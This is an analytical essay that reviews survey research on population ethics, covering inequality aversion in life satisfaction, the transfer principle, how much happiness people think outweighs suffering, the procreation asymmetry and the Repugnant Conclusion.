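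That isn't the whole explanation, because people answered the personal and social gambles differently. The two kinds of answer had a correlation of 0.62, so people who took more risks for themselves also tended to accept more inequality. But each kind of answer leaves over 60% of the variation in the other unexplained, and the typical social answer was much more cautious. Cooper and colleagues say that 73% of participants were more averse to inequality than to personal risk, although the heading in their results table also seems to include ties.

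The extra caution could reflect moral concern for the worst off or, as the researchers suggest, uncertainty about what others would want. It could also reflect reluctance to do harm. In the survey's sample question for policymakers, everyone starts at the level that the safe policy would preserve, so choosing the other policy makes some people worse off than they are now. Somebody could object to that and still think that a society which had always had half its people at 9 and half at 4 was better than one where everyone had always been at the safe level. The order of the questions may also matter, because the personal gambles always came first.

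Cooper and colleagues argue that AI systems making decisions for large populations should be more precautionary, to match the caution people show when choosing for others. That follows if the caution reflects a settled value. But if people are cautious because they don't know what others want, asking those others would be better than making AI systems more cautious.

One way to avoid the problem is to remove both the veil and the gambling. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked 2,068 UK adults how important it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from different starting levels. They set the value of moving from 2 to 3 at 100, and respondents rated each higher step from 0 to 100. The median ratings fell steadily, from 83 for the next step to 49 for the step from 9 to 10.

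These values reverse the verdict on the two societies. The steps from 4 to 6 are worth 80 + 72 = 152, and the steps from 6 to 9 are worth 69 + 60 + 50 = 179. The gain from 6 to 9 is larger than the loss from 6 to 4, so the society with half at 9 and half at 4 is better. The fitted α was 0.48, close to the value for the square root in the table above and well below the value for the logarithm.

Poor understanding explains some of the difference between the surveys, but not enough to change the result. In Layard and Oparina's survey, 21% of respondents said the questions made no sense to them at all, and they tended to give every step the same value. Among respondents who found the questions completely clear, α was 0.61, which still implies a preference for the unequal society.

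The way researchers ask seems to matter more. Research on income shows the same pattern. Estimates of α are usually between 0.1 and 0.5 when people consider taking money from someone richer to help someone poorer, and between 1 and over 3 when they choose between whole societies. The two life satisfaction surveys used different people, so they don't prove that any one person is inconsistent. But both surveys took place in the same country within a few months of each other, and their results support opposite conclusions.

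Without the veil, people can also favour those in their own position, which the veil was meant to prevent. In Layard and Oparina's survey, α was 0.53 among people who rated their own lives at 2 or below and 0.14 among those at 10. Satisfied people may have good reasons for caring less about inequality, but such favouritism would also produce this difference.

### Whether the steps are equal

Both surveys treat a curved function as a sign of aversion to inequality. It could also mean that a step low on the scale adds more welfare than a step higher up. Suppose that lives at 4, 6 and 9 contain 10, 30 and 45 units of welfare. A society with everyone at 6 then averages 30 units, while one with half at 4 and half at 9 averages 27.5. Someone who holds the total view would choose the equal society even if they had no aversion to inequality.

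Layard and Oparina assume that the steps on the scale are equal. They cite research showing that people's ratings vary by similar amounts on retest at every point of the scale, and that people give similar answers on a continuous line. This is some evidence that people space the numbers evenly, but it doesn't show that each step makes an equal difference to how well a life goes. Someone may find it just as easy to tell a 3 from a 4 as an 8 from a 9, and still think that escaping constant loneliness is worth more than getting an even better job. Cooper and colleagues make a similar distinction between how people perceive the scale and how much they value its levels.

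Cooper and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Peasgood and others that doesn't depend on attitudes to chance. It had people trade length of life against satisfaction and found only a mild curve. This suggests that the lower steps are somewhat bigger, but not enough to explain the strong aversion in the social gambles. The personal and social gambles also used the same levels, so if participants thought the lower steps were bigger, λ would have been higher in both. Unequal steps therefore can't explain why the typical λ was 6.1 in the social gambles and 2.2 in the personal ones.

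Moving the zero point can also change the result. The logarithmic calculation above treats the bottom of the scale as zero, but participants in the Peasgood study rated death as about equal to a life at 2. If we count from there, the levels 4, 6 and 9 become 2, 4 and 7. Half at 7 and half at 2 is only as good as everyone at 3.74, so the equal society, where everyone is at 4, now comes out better. The logarithm is undefined for anyone at or below the new zero, which is one reason lives below the neutral level need separate treatment.

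### Transfers in words and in numbers

All the curved functions above assume the transfer principle, which economists also use to measure inequality. Under this principle, inequality falls when a better-off person gives something to a worse-off person and still has more than them afterwards. If the total is unchanged, any curved function ranks the new distribution higher. Amiel and Cowell (1992), in *Measurement of Income Inequality*, tested whether 1,108 students in the US, the UK, Israel and Germany accepted this principle for incomes.

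They asked about it twice. One question described such a transfer in words, and 60% of the students agreed that inequality had fallen. The other gave only two lists of incomes, (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) and (1, 5, 6, 10, 13), which differ by a transfer of one unit from the person with 7 to the person with 4. Only 35% said that the first list was less equal, and 42% said that the second was.

Jancewicz, in *Measurement of Income Inequality Re-examined*, gave the questionnaire to 132 Polish students, with similar results: 55% accepted the principle when it was stated in words and 38% when it was presented in numbers. Only 23% accepted it in both forms, about what we would expect if the two answers were unrelated.

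She then interviewed ten of the participating students. Most hadn't noticed that the second list involved a transfer. When they read the verbal question, they had pictured a rich person giving to a poor one, not a poor person giving to someone slightly poorer. Some preferred the even spacing of the first list, or pointed out that the transfer left the poorest person further behind everyone else. When she showed them the conflict, they reluctantly changed one of their answers. One said that moving money to the poor seemed fair except in this case.

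Missing the transfer is a mistake, but objecting that the poorest person has been left behind is a reasonable view about inequality. Amiel and Cowell (1996), in *Distributional Orderings and the Transfer Principle*, argue that the standard version of the principle may not suit the way people see inequality. The students judged only how unequal the incomes were, so someone who makes this objection might still think the second list describes a better society. But if they think it is worse, no curve of the kind fitted in the two British surveys can represent their opinion, because such a curve assigns a value to each person's level separately, regardless of the gaps between people.

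Showing people more of the options at once can remove some inconsistencies. Jancewicz found that 24% of her students called (5, 8, 10) just as unequal as both (10, 16, 20) and (10, 13, 15). This implies that the last two lists are equally unequal, although the gap between richest and poorest is twice as large in (10, 16, 20). When she asked interviewees who had answered this way to rank all three lists together, most put them at different levels. Some had also chosen "the same" when they meant that they didn't know.

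## How many happy people outweigh the unhappy

Some futures contain lives below the neutral level, and anyone judging such a future has to decide how many good lives make up for the bad ones. On the total view, any surplus of happiness over suffering is enough. A strict negative utilitarian counts only the suffering, so no number of happy people is enough. Most people presumably hold a view between these two.

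In Study 1a of *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2021) recruited 474 American participants online. They asked about half of them to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always feel as though they are falling in love, while the rest always feel as though someone is torturing them. These participants said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that this world exists than that it doesn't. The average answer was 75.6%, or about three happy people for each unhappy one.

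The other half imagined that everyone in the world alternates between the two states, and said what share of the time people would have to be happy. Their average was 75.0%, almost the same as the first half's. The similarity is odd, because someone who suffers in the morning and is happy in the afternoon is at least partly compensated, whereas 240 people who suffer all their lives get nothing from the happiness of the other 760. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may replace the hard question about a population with the easier question of how good a single life with the same mixture would be.

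A ratio of three to one doesn't show that people give suffering three times the moral weight of happiness. As the researchers point out, people may think that torture is more intense than falling in love.

### Answers that don't fit the scale

Study 1b introduced a scale running from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, through 0, which feels neither good nor bad, to +100, the greatest bliss imaginable. Each of the 356 participants considered one of four worlds, in which the happy people were either extremely or mildly happy and the unhappy people either extremely or mildly unhappy.

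We can check the answers against this scale. If a share *p* of people are at +*h*, the rest are at −*s*, and each unit of suffering counts *w* times as much as a unit of happiness, the world breaks even when *p* × *h* = *w* × (1 − *p*) × *s*. When *w* is 1, the break-even share is *s*/(*h* + *s*). The last column below gives the value of *w* that would make the average answer correct, taking "extreme" as 100 and "mild" as 1.

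| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average answer | Break-even share with equal weights | Weight on suffering that fits the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Extreme | 72.0% | 50% | 2.6 |
| Mild | Extreme | 82.0% | 99% | 0.05 |
| Extreme | Mild | 61.9% | 1% | 162 |
| Mild | Mild | 64.6% | 50% | 1.8 |

No single weight comes close to fitting all four. In the second world, 82% of people are just above neutral and 18% are in the worst agony imaginable, so average welfare is −17. In the third, 62% are in bliss and 38% are barely below neutral, so average welfare is +62. Participants put both worlds at roughly the point where a world becomes worth having.

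Moral concern for the worst off might explain the third answer, since someone with that concern could refuse to let a few blissful people compensate for a large majority who are slightly unhappy. But it makes the second answer harder to explain, because extra concern for suffering or for the worst off should raise the required share above 99%, not lower it to 82%.

More likely, participants didn't take "mild" to mean level 1. The researchers call ±1 "mild" when they describe the scale, and participants read that +1 was a "very mild" form of happiness, but the question mentioned only "mildly happy" people and gave no number. If mild means 60 and suffering counts 2.6 times as much as happiness, the break-even shares in the second and third worlds are 81% and 61%, very close to the actual answers, though the fourth would be 72%, which is too high. Participants therefore answered roughly as though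 extreme feelings were less than twice as strong as mild ones.

Participants wanted more happy people to outweigh extreme suffering than mild suffering, and Caviola and colleagues conclude that people are sensitive to intensity. But the answers changed far too little for the differences in intensity on the scale. When the suffering was mild, there was no statistically significant difference between the number of mildly happy people and the number of blissful people that participants wanted.

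These averages could combine careful and careless answers. That might be true for the second world, where the reported average and spread allow up to about 59% of participants to have answered 99% or more. For the third world, they allow no more than about 15% to have answered 1% or less, so at least about 85% either didn't weigh happiness and suffering equally or didn't use the numbers.

### Suffering of equal intensity

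In Study 1c, Caviola and colleagues tried to separate how bad people think suffering is from how intense they think it is. They told 278 participants that the good and bad experiences were mild and equally intense, so that anyone who had an hour of each would call the two hours neutral overall. They excluded four other people who rejected this. On average, participants still wanted 61.8% of people to be happy, or 60.4% of the time within a life to be happy. The researchers describe this as about 1.5 times as much happiness as suffering, and conclude that people give suffering extra moral weight.

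Participants who asked for more than 51% weren't contradicting what they had accepted. They could believe that a person would call the two hours neutral and still think the bad hour matters more morally.

However, the most common answer in both groups was 51%. The Unjournal, which commissions expert evaluations of published research, asked two reviewers to assess the paper, and Reinstein summarises their reports. One reviewer, an anonymous economist, objects to presenting an average of differing moral positions as what "people believe", because the average may be nobody's view. In Study 1c, for example, about 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, giving suffering little or no extra weight. The other 63% must then have averaged about 67%, or two happy people for each unhappy one, so the reported ratio of 1.5 describes neither group.

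The researchers acknowledge that a substantial proportion of participants weighed happiness and suffering equally. They note that only 19.6% answered 50% or 51% in the corresponding part of Study 1b, where participants were not told that the intensities were equal. Part of the apparent concern about suffering in the earlier studies was probably a belief that suffering is more intense than happiness.

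### Adding one person at a time

The next two studies asked about adding a single person. In Study 2a, 157 participants imagined a world of a million people, all at level 0, and rated how much better or worse it would be with one more person at +100 or at −100, on a scale from 1 ("much worse") through 4 ("equally good") to 7 ("much better"). In Study 2b, 369 new participants each rated adding one such person either to an empty world or to a world of 10 billion people at level 0.

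| World before the addition | Rating with a happy person added | Rating with an unhappy person added |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 5.64 | 2.38 |
| 1 million neutral people | 5.06 | 3.08 |
| 10 billion neutral people | 4.74 | 3.14 |

People no longer seemed to give suffering extra weight. In the empty world, the happy person raised the rating by 1.64 points from the midpoint and the unhappy person lowered it by 1.62. The researchers had predicted that the unhappy person would matter more, but found no significant difference in any of the three worlds.

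The ratings are weak evidence that people weigh the two equally, though. The scale has three steps on each side of the midpoint, and someone who chooses "5" for one change and "3" for another may not mean that the changes are equally large. The anonymous evaluator also doubts that studies of this size can show that there is no difference. The researchers chose both sample sizes by rough approximation.

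The size of the existing population affected the ratings in a way that neither of the simplest views predicts. On the total view, an extra person at +100 adds the same amount to any world, but participants rated the improvement about half as large when 10 billion people already existed. On the average view, that person raises the average of the 10-billion-person world by a hundred-millionth of a point, so the ratings should hardly have changed. Participants also thought that adding a neutral person to the world of one million made it slightly better (4.23), though on both views it makes no difference.

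The two sets of studies are hard to reconcile. Suppose a world is built by adding extremely happy and extremely unhappy people one by one to an empty one. If each happy person adds as much value as each unhappy person takes away, the world breaks even when 50% of its people are happy, but participants in Study 1b wanted 72%. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people judge a change to a population differently from its final state. Judging them differently is coherent only if the value of a population isn't the sum of what each person contributes. Since different people took part in each study, the results don't show that any one person gave inconsistent answers.

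Stijn Bruers, the other Unjournal evaluator, has a simpler explanation. In the first three studies, participants said what would make a world "overall positive". He suggests also asking what would make it "overall negative". People who want 72% to be happy before they call a world positive might want 72% to be unhappy before they call it negative, and have no firm opinion about anything in between. If so, they would be weighing happiness and suffering equally, as they seemed to do in Studies 2a and 2b, and the high percentages would reflect only their reluctance to commit.

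The data don't rule this out. The critical-range views described earlier allow for a similar gap, in which one population is neither better nor worse than another. Caviola and colleagues report that in preliminary studies the ratio depended heavily on how they framed the question, and admit that some participants may have thought certain populations couldn't be ranked. If people instead called a world negative as soon as 28% of its inhabitants were unhappy, that would be good evidence that they do give suffering more weight. This would be easy to test, but Reinstein looked for follow-up studies and found none.

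Bruers's explanation can't account for every result. Reluctance to call a world positive should raise the percentage of happy people required, but the 82% given for mild happiness against extreme suffering is already too low.

### Reasons to have a child

Philosophers have often claimed that people intuitively accept the procreation asymmetry, the view that there is a reason not to conceive a child who would be miserable but no reason to conceive a child just because it would be happy. The participants in Studies 2a and 2b did not seem to agree, since they thought that an extra happy person made the world better.

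Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of population ethics*, had tested the idea with a more familiar decision, in which a couple with two children see reasons for and against having a third. Participants read a list of facts the couple might learn, such as that the child would be especially good at sports, and classified each as an ethical reason for having the child, a reason against, or irrelevant. In two studies, with 232 and 186 participants, about 74% said that an especially happy life was a reason for having the child and an especially unhappy life was a reason against. Only 12.5% in one study and 15.1% in the other gave the answers that the procreation asymmetry predicts.

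The question did not measure how strong the reasons were. Someone who thinks a miserable life is ten times as bad as a happy life is good would be among the 74%.

Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that the design can't show even this much. A happy child might delight its parents and siblings, which would be a different kind of reason to have it. The couple are also undecided, perhaps because they fear that the child will have a severe illness. Learning that the child will be happy would calm that fear, but this only removes a reason against having the child. If the child may fall ill but have enough joy to make up for it, the joy might likewise only cancel a reason against. Participants with any of these thoughts had only three boxes to choose from, and would probably have ticked "reason for".

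Spears had tested the first possibility in a later study by telling some participants that everyone except the child would be equally well off either way, which made no difference. Aaron replies that the couple might not know this. His other two objections are harder to test because they concern the child's own welfare.

He also points out that support was much lower in Spears's later studies, which described the child's quality of life as a number from 0 to 10. No more than about 47% of participants counted even a life at 10 as a reason to have the child. In one of those studies, the figure was about 56% among people who had just taken a short test of careful thinking, made up of a few tricky sums, and about 38% among those who hadn't. Both the wording and the test therefore seem to have affected whether most people accepted that a happy life is a reason to create it.

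Spears (2022), in *Reply to Aaron*, concedes that the true share of people who find the procreation asymmetry plausible is almost certainly not any of the numbers in his paper. He thinks this weakens the case for the asymmetry more than his own, because several of the asymmetry's defenders rely on its being intuitive. He argues that an intuition shared by a quarter, a half or three-quarters of people, depending on the question, can't outweigh principles with stronger support. This is a fair reply to a philosopher who appeals to what everyone finds obvious, but it applies equally to anyone who cites the 74% as proof that people value creating happy lives.

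### Weighting the world's suffering

Contestabile (2022), in *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?*, applies these ratios to the Gallup World Poll, which asks people in more than 150 countries to place their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best). The average from 2005 to 2011 was 5.3. Surveys like this usually support the view that there is more happiness than suffering in the world, but Contestabile argues that they do so only because they give the two equal weight.

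He treats step 5 as neutral and multiplies the percentage of people on each of the other steps by that step's distance from 5. With equal weights, this gives 97.3 units of happiness and 64.1 of suffering. He then multiplies the suffering by 1.5 at step 4, by 3 at step 0 and by intermediate values at steps 1 to 3. This raises suffering to 137.9 units, or 58.6% of the combined total.

Contestabile is right that equal weighting is also a moral assumption, and that reports on well-being rarely defend it. But his result, which he calls provisional, depends heavily on the weights. If every unit of suffering has the same weight, the balance turns negative only when that weight exceeds 1.52. The figure of "about 1.5" from Study 1c, the only one of the first three studies to make the intensities equal, is almost exactly at that threshold. The most common answer in that study, 51%, implies a weight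 of 1.04, which leaves the balance clearly positive. The weight of 3 comes from comparing torture with falling in love. Contestabile also multiplies each weight by the intensity of the suffering, which the participants in Study 1b apparently didn't do when answering.

The position of the neutral level matters even more. If we move it from step 5 to step 4, there are 166.4 units of happiness and 33.2 of suffering, and tripling the suffering doesn't reverse the balance. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks life becomes worth living at perhaps step 1 or 2. Contestabile replies that the point where life becomes worth living can be lower than the point where happiness and suffering balance, because people may prefer a life of moderate suffering to not existing. For the balance point, he cites a pilot survey of 128 people, who on average put the boundary between satisfied and dissatisfied at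 5.3.

The distinction is reasonable, but it creates a problem for his calculation. Participants in Studies 1a and 1b judged whether it would be better for a world to exist than not to exist, so their weights apply to the threshold for existence, which he sets aside. Also, some people on step 4 are probably not suffering. Contestabile cites evidence that low scores go with stress and unpleasant feelings, but someone may be disappointed with their life and still have more good days than bad.

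He considers his estimate conservative because surveys miss many homeless, displaced and seriously ill people. That may well be true, but it concerns the data and would apply with any set of weights.

### Preventing the worst futures

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* argues that if governments represented the public's views about populations, they would care more about preventing vast miserable populations than about creating vast happy ones. It doesn't claim that the public is right.

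Some of the essay's evidence comes from another experiment by Caviola and colleagues, in which participants' preference for larger happy populations weakened as the numbers grew, while their preference for smaller unhappy ones strengthened. The essay also uses a pilot study in which 172 people imagined pushing a button to create a world with 10 people who generally suffer and some number who are generally happy. The median participant wanted 1,000 happy people, a ratio of 100 to 1.

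That ratio is over thirty times the one in Study 1a, although the people in the pilot study only "generally suffer" and those in Study 1a feel as though they are constantly being tortured. If the answers measured how bad people think suffering is, the ratio should be higher in Study 1a. The format of the question may explain some of the gap, because a ratio of 100 to 1 is 99% as a percentage, which doesn't look far from the 75% in Study 1a.

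People's answers probably also depend on whether they have to cause the outcome themselves. In an older pilot study that Caviola and colleagues describe, 14 people could press a button to give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure. All refused, and 13 said that no number of beneficiaries would change their minds. They may have agreed with Karl Popper, whom Contestabile quotes, that one person's pain can't be outweighed by another's pleasure. Or they may have thought the resulting world would be better but been unwilling to hurt somebody to bring it about. Contestabile offers a third possibility, that being responsible for the outcome makes people imagine the suffering more vividly.

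Answers about actions might be the relevant ones for a claim about governments, since governments act. A public that would refuse to push the button might also oppose founding space settlements if some settlers would live in misery. But this would show that people are reluctant to cause suffering, not that they want to put effort into preventing suffering that others might cause.

The essay's other surveys are less one-sided than its title. In one survey of 14,866 people, minimising suffering was the most popular aim for a future civilisation, but only about a third ranked it first. In another, fewer than half (about 45% of 99 people) said that no number of happy years would persuade them to accept a minute of extreme suffering. The essay doesn't mention the equal ratings for adding a happy or an unhappy person.

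Even if preventing misery really does matter more than creating happiness, what to do first also depends on the chance of success. Suppose that preventing a miserable population counts three times as much as creating a happy one of the same size. If a government is four times as likely to succeed at creating the happy population, and the costs are the same, it should still start with that.

Caviola and colleagues interpret their own results in almost the opposite way. In some of their other experiments, participants asked to reflect moved closer to the total view, and the researchers suggest that many people might, after careful thought, consider vast numbers of happy people extremely desirable. They add that it is too early to draw practical conclusions.

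## Small happy populations against large ones

Saying that a future's people are generally satisfied leaves out how many of them there are. That omission matters if having more happy people makes a future better. Caviola and colleagues tested whether people think it does in their last four experiments, Studies 3a to 3d, by asking Americans to choose between civilisations that differed in size, in how happy each inhabitant was, or in both.

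### Ten times as many people

In Study 3a, 789 participants compared two civilisations, one ten times as large as the other. For half the participants, the inhabitants of both were equally happy, and for the other half they were equally unhappy. Both civilisations would last for millions of years, with several Earth-like planets to live on and no overpopulation. Participants said which they would prefer to come into existence, from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) through 4 (no preference) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger). Everyone then made the same comparisons for people with neutral lives.

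| Inhabitants | 1,000 or 10,000 | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

On the average view, every figure in the table should be 4. On the total view, the top row should be above 4, the middle row exactly 4 and the bottom row below 4. The total view fits the answers better, but it can't explain why participants preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. When the researchers asked for the ideal size of a happy civilisation, the median answer was 1.5 million. For an unhappy civilisation it was 100, though on the total view the ideal number of unhappy people is zero.

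The researchers conclude that as populations grow, people become less sensitive to extra happy people and more sensitive to extra unhappy ones. The ratings for neutral populations suggest a simpler explanation, which is that participants seem to have disliked huge civilisations whatever the lives in them were like. Ratings for neutral populations fell by 1.17 points from the smallest size to the largest, compared with 1.41 points for happy ones. Relative to neutral populations of the same size, happy ones were rated 0.47, 0.35 and 0.23 points higher as size increased, and unhappy ones 1.61, 1.42 and 1.16 points lower. Unhappiness still had the larger effect at every size, but that effect shrank instead of growing. This comparison treats the rating scale as evenly spaced, so it is only a rough guide.

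Several participants wrote that very large civilisations might be overcrowded, so they were judging a different future from the one described. The instructions had ruled out overcrowding, and the researchers had already excluded 38 people who didn't accept that.

Spears (2017), in *Making people happy or making happy people?*, had the same difficulty. In three of his studies, participants chose between smaller populations with higher average incomes and larger ones with lower incomes, and they valued both size and income. In another, they ranked populations of "10 billion" or "many more" people with bad, good or excellent lives. 46% of participants ranked the larger population above the smaller one when the lives were excellent, and 35% did when they were good. When the lives were bad, 69% preferred the smaller population. Some comments again mentioned overpopulation, and "many more" could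 mean 11 billion or 11 trillion. Spears concludes that population size is not neutral for most purposes of this kind, and that many people, though not all, would prefer more good lives if the average fell little or not at all.

### The pull of the average

Study 3b kept total happiness constant. One comparison was between 4,000 people at +60 and 6,000 people at +40, on the scale from −100 to +100. Both civilisations contain 240,000 units of happiness, so someone who holds the total view should be indifferent. The 427 participants who saw happy populations strongly preferred the smaller, happier one, with an average rating of 2.28. Those who saw unhappy populations preferred 6,000 people at −40 to 4,000 at −60 about as strongly.

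Many participants didn't realise that the totals were equal. About 80% could say which civilisation had the better average, but only 47% said that the totals were the same. When the researchers asked for the total welfare of the smaller civilisation, only 35% of participants calculated it correctly for happy populations and 26% for unhappy ones. More than a third gave the two totals as 60 and 40, so they hadn't multiplied by the number of people. Anyone who made this mistake would have thought that one civilisation had both the better average and the better total, so we can't tell from their choice whether they care more about averages.

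Miscalculation can't be the whole explanation, because participants who got every check question right showed the same pattern. But the totals were tied, so even a slight concern for the average would have decided the choice.

Study 3c is a better test of how much people care about the average, because participants had to choose between a better average and a better total. They compared 1,000 people at +100 with a much larger population at a lower level, or 1,000 people at −100 with a much larger population that was less unhappy. The researchers told some of the 461 participants to follow their gut reaction and others to think long and hard. In the table, a rating of 1 favours the civilisation with the better average and 7 favours the one with the better total.

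| Larger civilisation | Size of its total, relative to the smaller | Happy: gut | Happy: reflection | Unhappy: gut | Unhappy: reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at ±90 | 90 times | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.34 | 4.76 |
| 100,000 at ±70 | 70 times | 3.51 | 4.21 | 3.55 | 4.06 |
| 100,000 at ±50 | 50 times | 2.71 | 3.28 | 3.12 | 3.19 |
| 1 million at ±50 | 500 times | 2.87 | 3.49 | 3.44 | 3.77 |
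| 1 billion at ±50 | 500,000 times | 2.91 | 3.55 | 3.80 | 4.22 |

Participants accepted a drop in happiness from +100 to +90 in exchange for a hundred times as many people. They were roughly undecided about a drop to +70 and rejected a drop to +50. At +50, raising the number of people from 100,000 to a billion hardly changed their answers.

A critical-level view would fit these answers well, but it implies that some happy lives make the world worse, and it doesn't explain the answers about unhappy populations. The two civilisations in the +70 comparison are equally good if 1,000 × (100 − *c*) = 100,000 × (70 − *c*), which makes the critical level, *c*, about 69.7. People at +90 then add value and people at +50 subtract it, so no number of people at +50 could be enough. But +50 is halfway to the greatest bliss imaginable, and few people would say that such a life makes the world worse. Every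 unhappy life is far below 69.7, so a billion of them should be much worse than a thousand. Yet participants were on average close to undecided between 1,000 people in the worst suffering imaginable and a billion people suffering half as badly.

One of the reviewers whose reports Reinstein summarises asks whether answers like these express moral intuitions or are random behaviour by people forced into an unfamiliar framework. The answers don't look random, because ratings fell steadily as the level dropped from 90 to 70 to 50. But participants may have relied on whichever number was easiest to use. Caviola and colleagues point out that anyone can see that +90 is close to the top of the scale, but readers have no reference point for judging whether a total of 9 million is a lot.

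### Adding sufferers to a miserable world

Study 3d led to the strangest result. It compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at −100 with one that also had another 1,000 people at −90, −50 or −10, living so far away that the two groups would never meet. The extra people benefit nobody, and their own lives are not worth living. The only change in the figures that could count as an improvement is the higher average, which rises least, from −100 to −95, when the extra people are at −90.

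Participants tended to favour adding people to a population at −100 when the extra people would suffer less than those already there. On the same scale as before, where 1 favours the better average, gut reactions averaged 2.27 when the extra people were at −10 and 3.30 when they were at −90, which is close to the worst suffering imaginable. With the signs reversed, participants leaned against adding people at +10 to a population at +100 (2.71), although the extra people's lives would have been worth living.

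The 482 participants also answered a general question about whether it is good or bad for people to come into existence if they are less happy, or less unhappy, than the existing average. This time they said that adding happy people was good and adding unhappy people was bad. Of those who judged happy populations, 27% contradicted themselves by agreeing with the total view on the general question and the average view in the concrete cases, as did 35% of those who judged unhappy populations.

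Caviola and colleagues suggest that when people see two populations side by side, they judge each as a whole and overlook that one contains the other. People may instead be judging a single life, as they perhaps did in Study 1a. A life spent half at −100 and half at −90 is better than one spent entirely at −100, but nobody in either civilisation lives such a mixed life.

Instructions to reflect moved the answers towards the total view in both studies, typically by about half a point or less. People told not to follow their first reaction "blindly" may take this as a hint to change it. If the instruction had only made people less certain, every average should have moved towards 4, but the rating for 100,000 people at +90 rose from 4.79 to 5.04. Participants told to reflect still gave the oddest answer, leaning towards adding people at −90 (3.65), and for unhappy populations in Study 3d the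 effect of reflection was not statistically significant. The researchers don't claim that reflection always favours totals. If a description made totals easier to see than averages, gut reactions might favour totals instead.

### Birds and percentages

Other research has found that people pay little attention to totals, a tendency called scope insensitivity. In a standard example, a 1992 study by Desvousges and colleagues, people were willing to pay roughly the same amount to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

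The main criticism of the study is that its questionnaire also gave the birds as a share of their whole population, and even the largest share was about 2%. Respondents could reasonably have taken all three figures to mean "a small fraction of the birds". Each person also saw only one of the numbers, with nothing to compare it with. A payment also differs from a rating of an outcome, because someone who can spare £50 for wildlife might give £50 in each case.

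If the critics are right, respondents did consider size, but they judged it in relative terms, which causes other errors. In a 2006 study by Bartels, participants preferred saving 225 people out of 300 (75%) to saving 230 out of 900 (26%), even though the first option saves five fewer people. Psychologists call this proportion dominance, and Bartels found that it weakened when people reflected.

Caviola and colleagues think the same mental process may explain the preference for high averages, since an average, like a percentage, can stay the same however many people there are. That preference is less clearly a mistake, though. Some philosophers and economists have defended the average view, whereas few people would defend letting five more people die for the sake of a percentage. People also don't ignore numbers altogether. In Study 3a, they preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000 when the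 lives were equally good and the populations small.

### The Repugnant Conclusion in two steps

The most famous judgement about population size is also a choice between two summaries. One describes at least ten billion people whose lives all go very well, and the other describes a much larger population whose lives are barely worth living. Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is that for any population of the first kind, some imaginable population of the second kind would be better, other things being equal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, writers such as Henry Sidgwick had already noticed that the population with the greatest total happiness may not have the highest average happiness, but Parfit showed how hard the conclusion is to avoid.

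The total view leads directly to this conclusion. Ten billion people at +100 have a total welfare of 1,000 billion, and slightly more than 1,000 billion people at +1 would have a higher total. But people who reject the total view can be led to the same conclusion in two steps, by the mere-addition argument. Here is a version with numbers.

| World | Inhabitants | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
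| A | 10 billion at +100 | 100 | 1,000 billion |
| A+ | 10 billion at +101 and 1,990 billion at +1 | 1.5 | 3,000 billion |
| Z | 2,000 billion at +2 | 2 | 4,000 billion |

Going from A to A+ makes all the original people slightly happier and adds people whose lives are worth living. Nobody is worse off, and the added people have no reason to complain, so A+ seems better than A. Going from A+ to Z takes 99 points from each of the 10 billion fortunate people and gives one point to each of the 1,990 billion others. The losses total 990 billion points and the gains 1,990 billion, so Z has a higher total and average than A+. It also has perfect equality, so it seems better than A+. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A.

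To avoid this result, a person has to reject one of the two steps or deny that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next. Someone who holds the average view will reject the move to A+, because the average falls from 100 to 1.5. Someone who thinks excellence matters more than any number of small gains will reject the move to Z.

Study 3d bears on the move to A+ because it asked about adding people at +10 to a population at +100. Participants leaned against this when they saw the two populations, even after reflection (3.39), but when asked in general terms, they approved of adding people who were less happy than average. So their judgment of the argument's most important step depended on how the researchers presented it. Stijn Bruers, one of the reviewers, suggests testing whether people still make the same choice between two populations when a third becomes available and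 they learn where their answers lead. Showing them A, A+ and Z together would test this.

Valuing things other than welfare doesn't avoid the Repugnant Conclusion either. *Population ethics and conflict-of-value imprecision* points out that the comparison assumes the populations are roughly equal in every other respect that matters. The conclusion is therefore a problem for any theory on which welfare matters when all else is equal.

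### Reasons to distrust the repugnance

Some philosophers accept the conclusion and argue that the intuition against it is an error. Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, quotes John Broome as saying that populations in the tens of billions are "beyond intuition", however good a philosopher someone is. Broome compares intuition to the skill of early bridge builders, who could judge a log by eye because they had long experience of wood. Spanning wide rivers with steel required engineering, and he thinks we should similarly rely on theory when populations are very large.

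Michael Huemer has raised similar doubts, and also questions whether people add up small amounts properly. An online textbook chapter, *Population Ethics*, distinguishes people's difficulty in grasping very large numbers from their difficulty in seeing that many small values can add up to a very large one. If someone pictures Z as a crowded city instead of 2,000 billion people, its tiny benefits will seem to add up to almost nothing.

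People may also picture the wrong lives. *The repugnant conclusion is not a problem for the total view*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that they mistake "barely worth living" for "terrible", or answer a question about which life they would prefer to live. Study 3c provides some evidence of the first mistake. Of its 622 original participants, 159 failed a question about the meaning of level 0, which the researchers had defined as feeling neither good nor bad. Ninety-six of them, or 15% of the total, thought that someone at level 0 was extremely unhappy. They would presumably have thought that people at +1 were miserable too.

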